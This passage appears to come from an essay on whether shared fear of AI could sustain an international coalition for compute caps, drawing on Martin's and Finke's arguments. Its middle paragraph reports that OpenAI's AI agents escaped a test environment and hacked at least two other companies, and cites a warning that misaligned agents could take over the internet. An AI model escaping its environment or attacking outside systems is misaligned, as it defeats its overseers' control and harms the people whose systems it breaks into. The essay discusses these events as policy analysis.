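Shared fear of harm could hold a coalition together without bribes or threats. In Martin's terms, the members' interests would coincide, because each would want to stop a violation whatever the others did. Finke assumes governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when that fear led them to accept inspections they might otherwise have rejected as intrusive.

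There are signs of such fear within the industry. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident rattled OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and led the company to pause its training. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, the same month, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that became necessary. In September, Amodei worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

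Governments have so far agreed to much less than these warnings would suggest. Fear can also make them race if they most fear a rival with better AI. Amodei opposes a pause partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

Fear may also fade if a limit works. Finke considers the absence of AI-related incidents as a possible condition for relaxing a compute cap, but warns that a period without incidents under the cap would be little evidence that development is safe without it. Developers who wanted the limit lifted would still cite that record, and voters would find their argument more persuasive with each year that passed without an incident.
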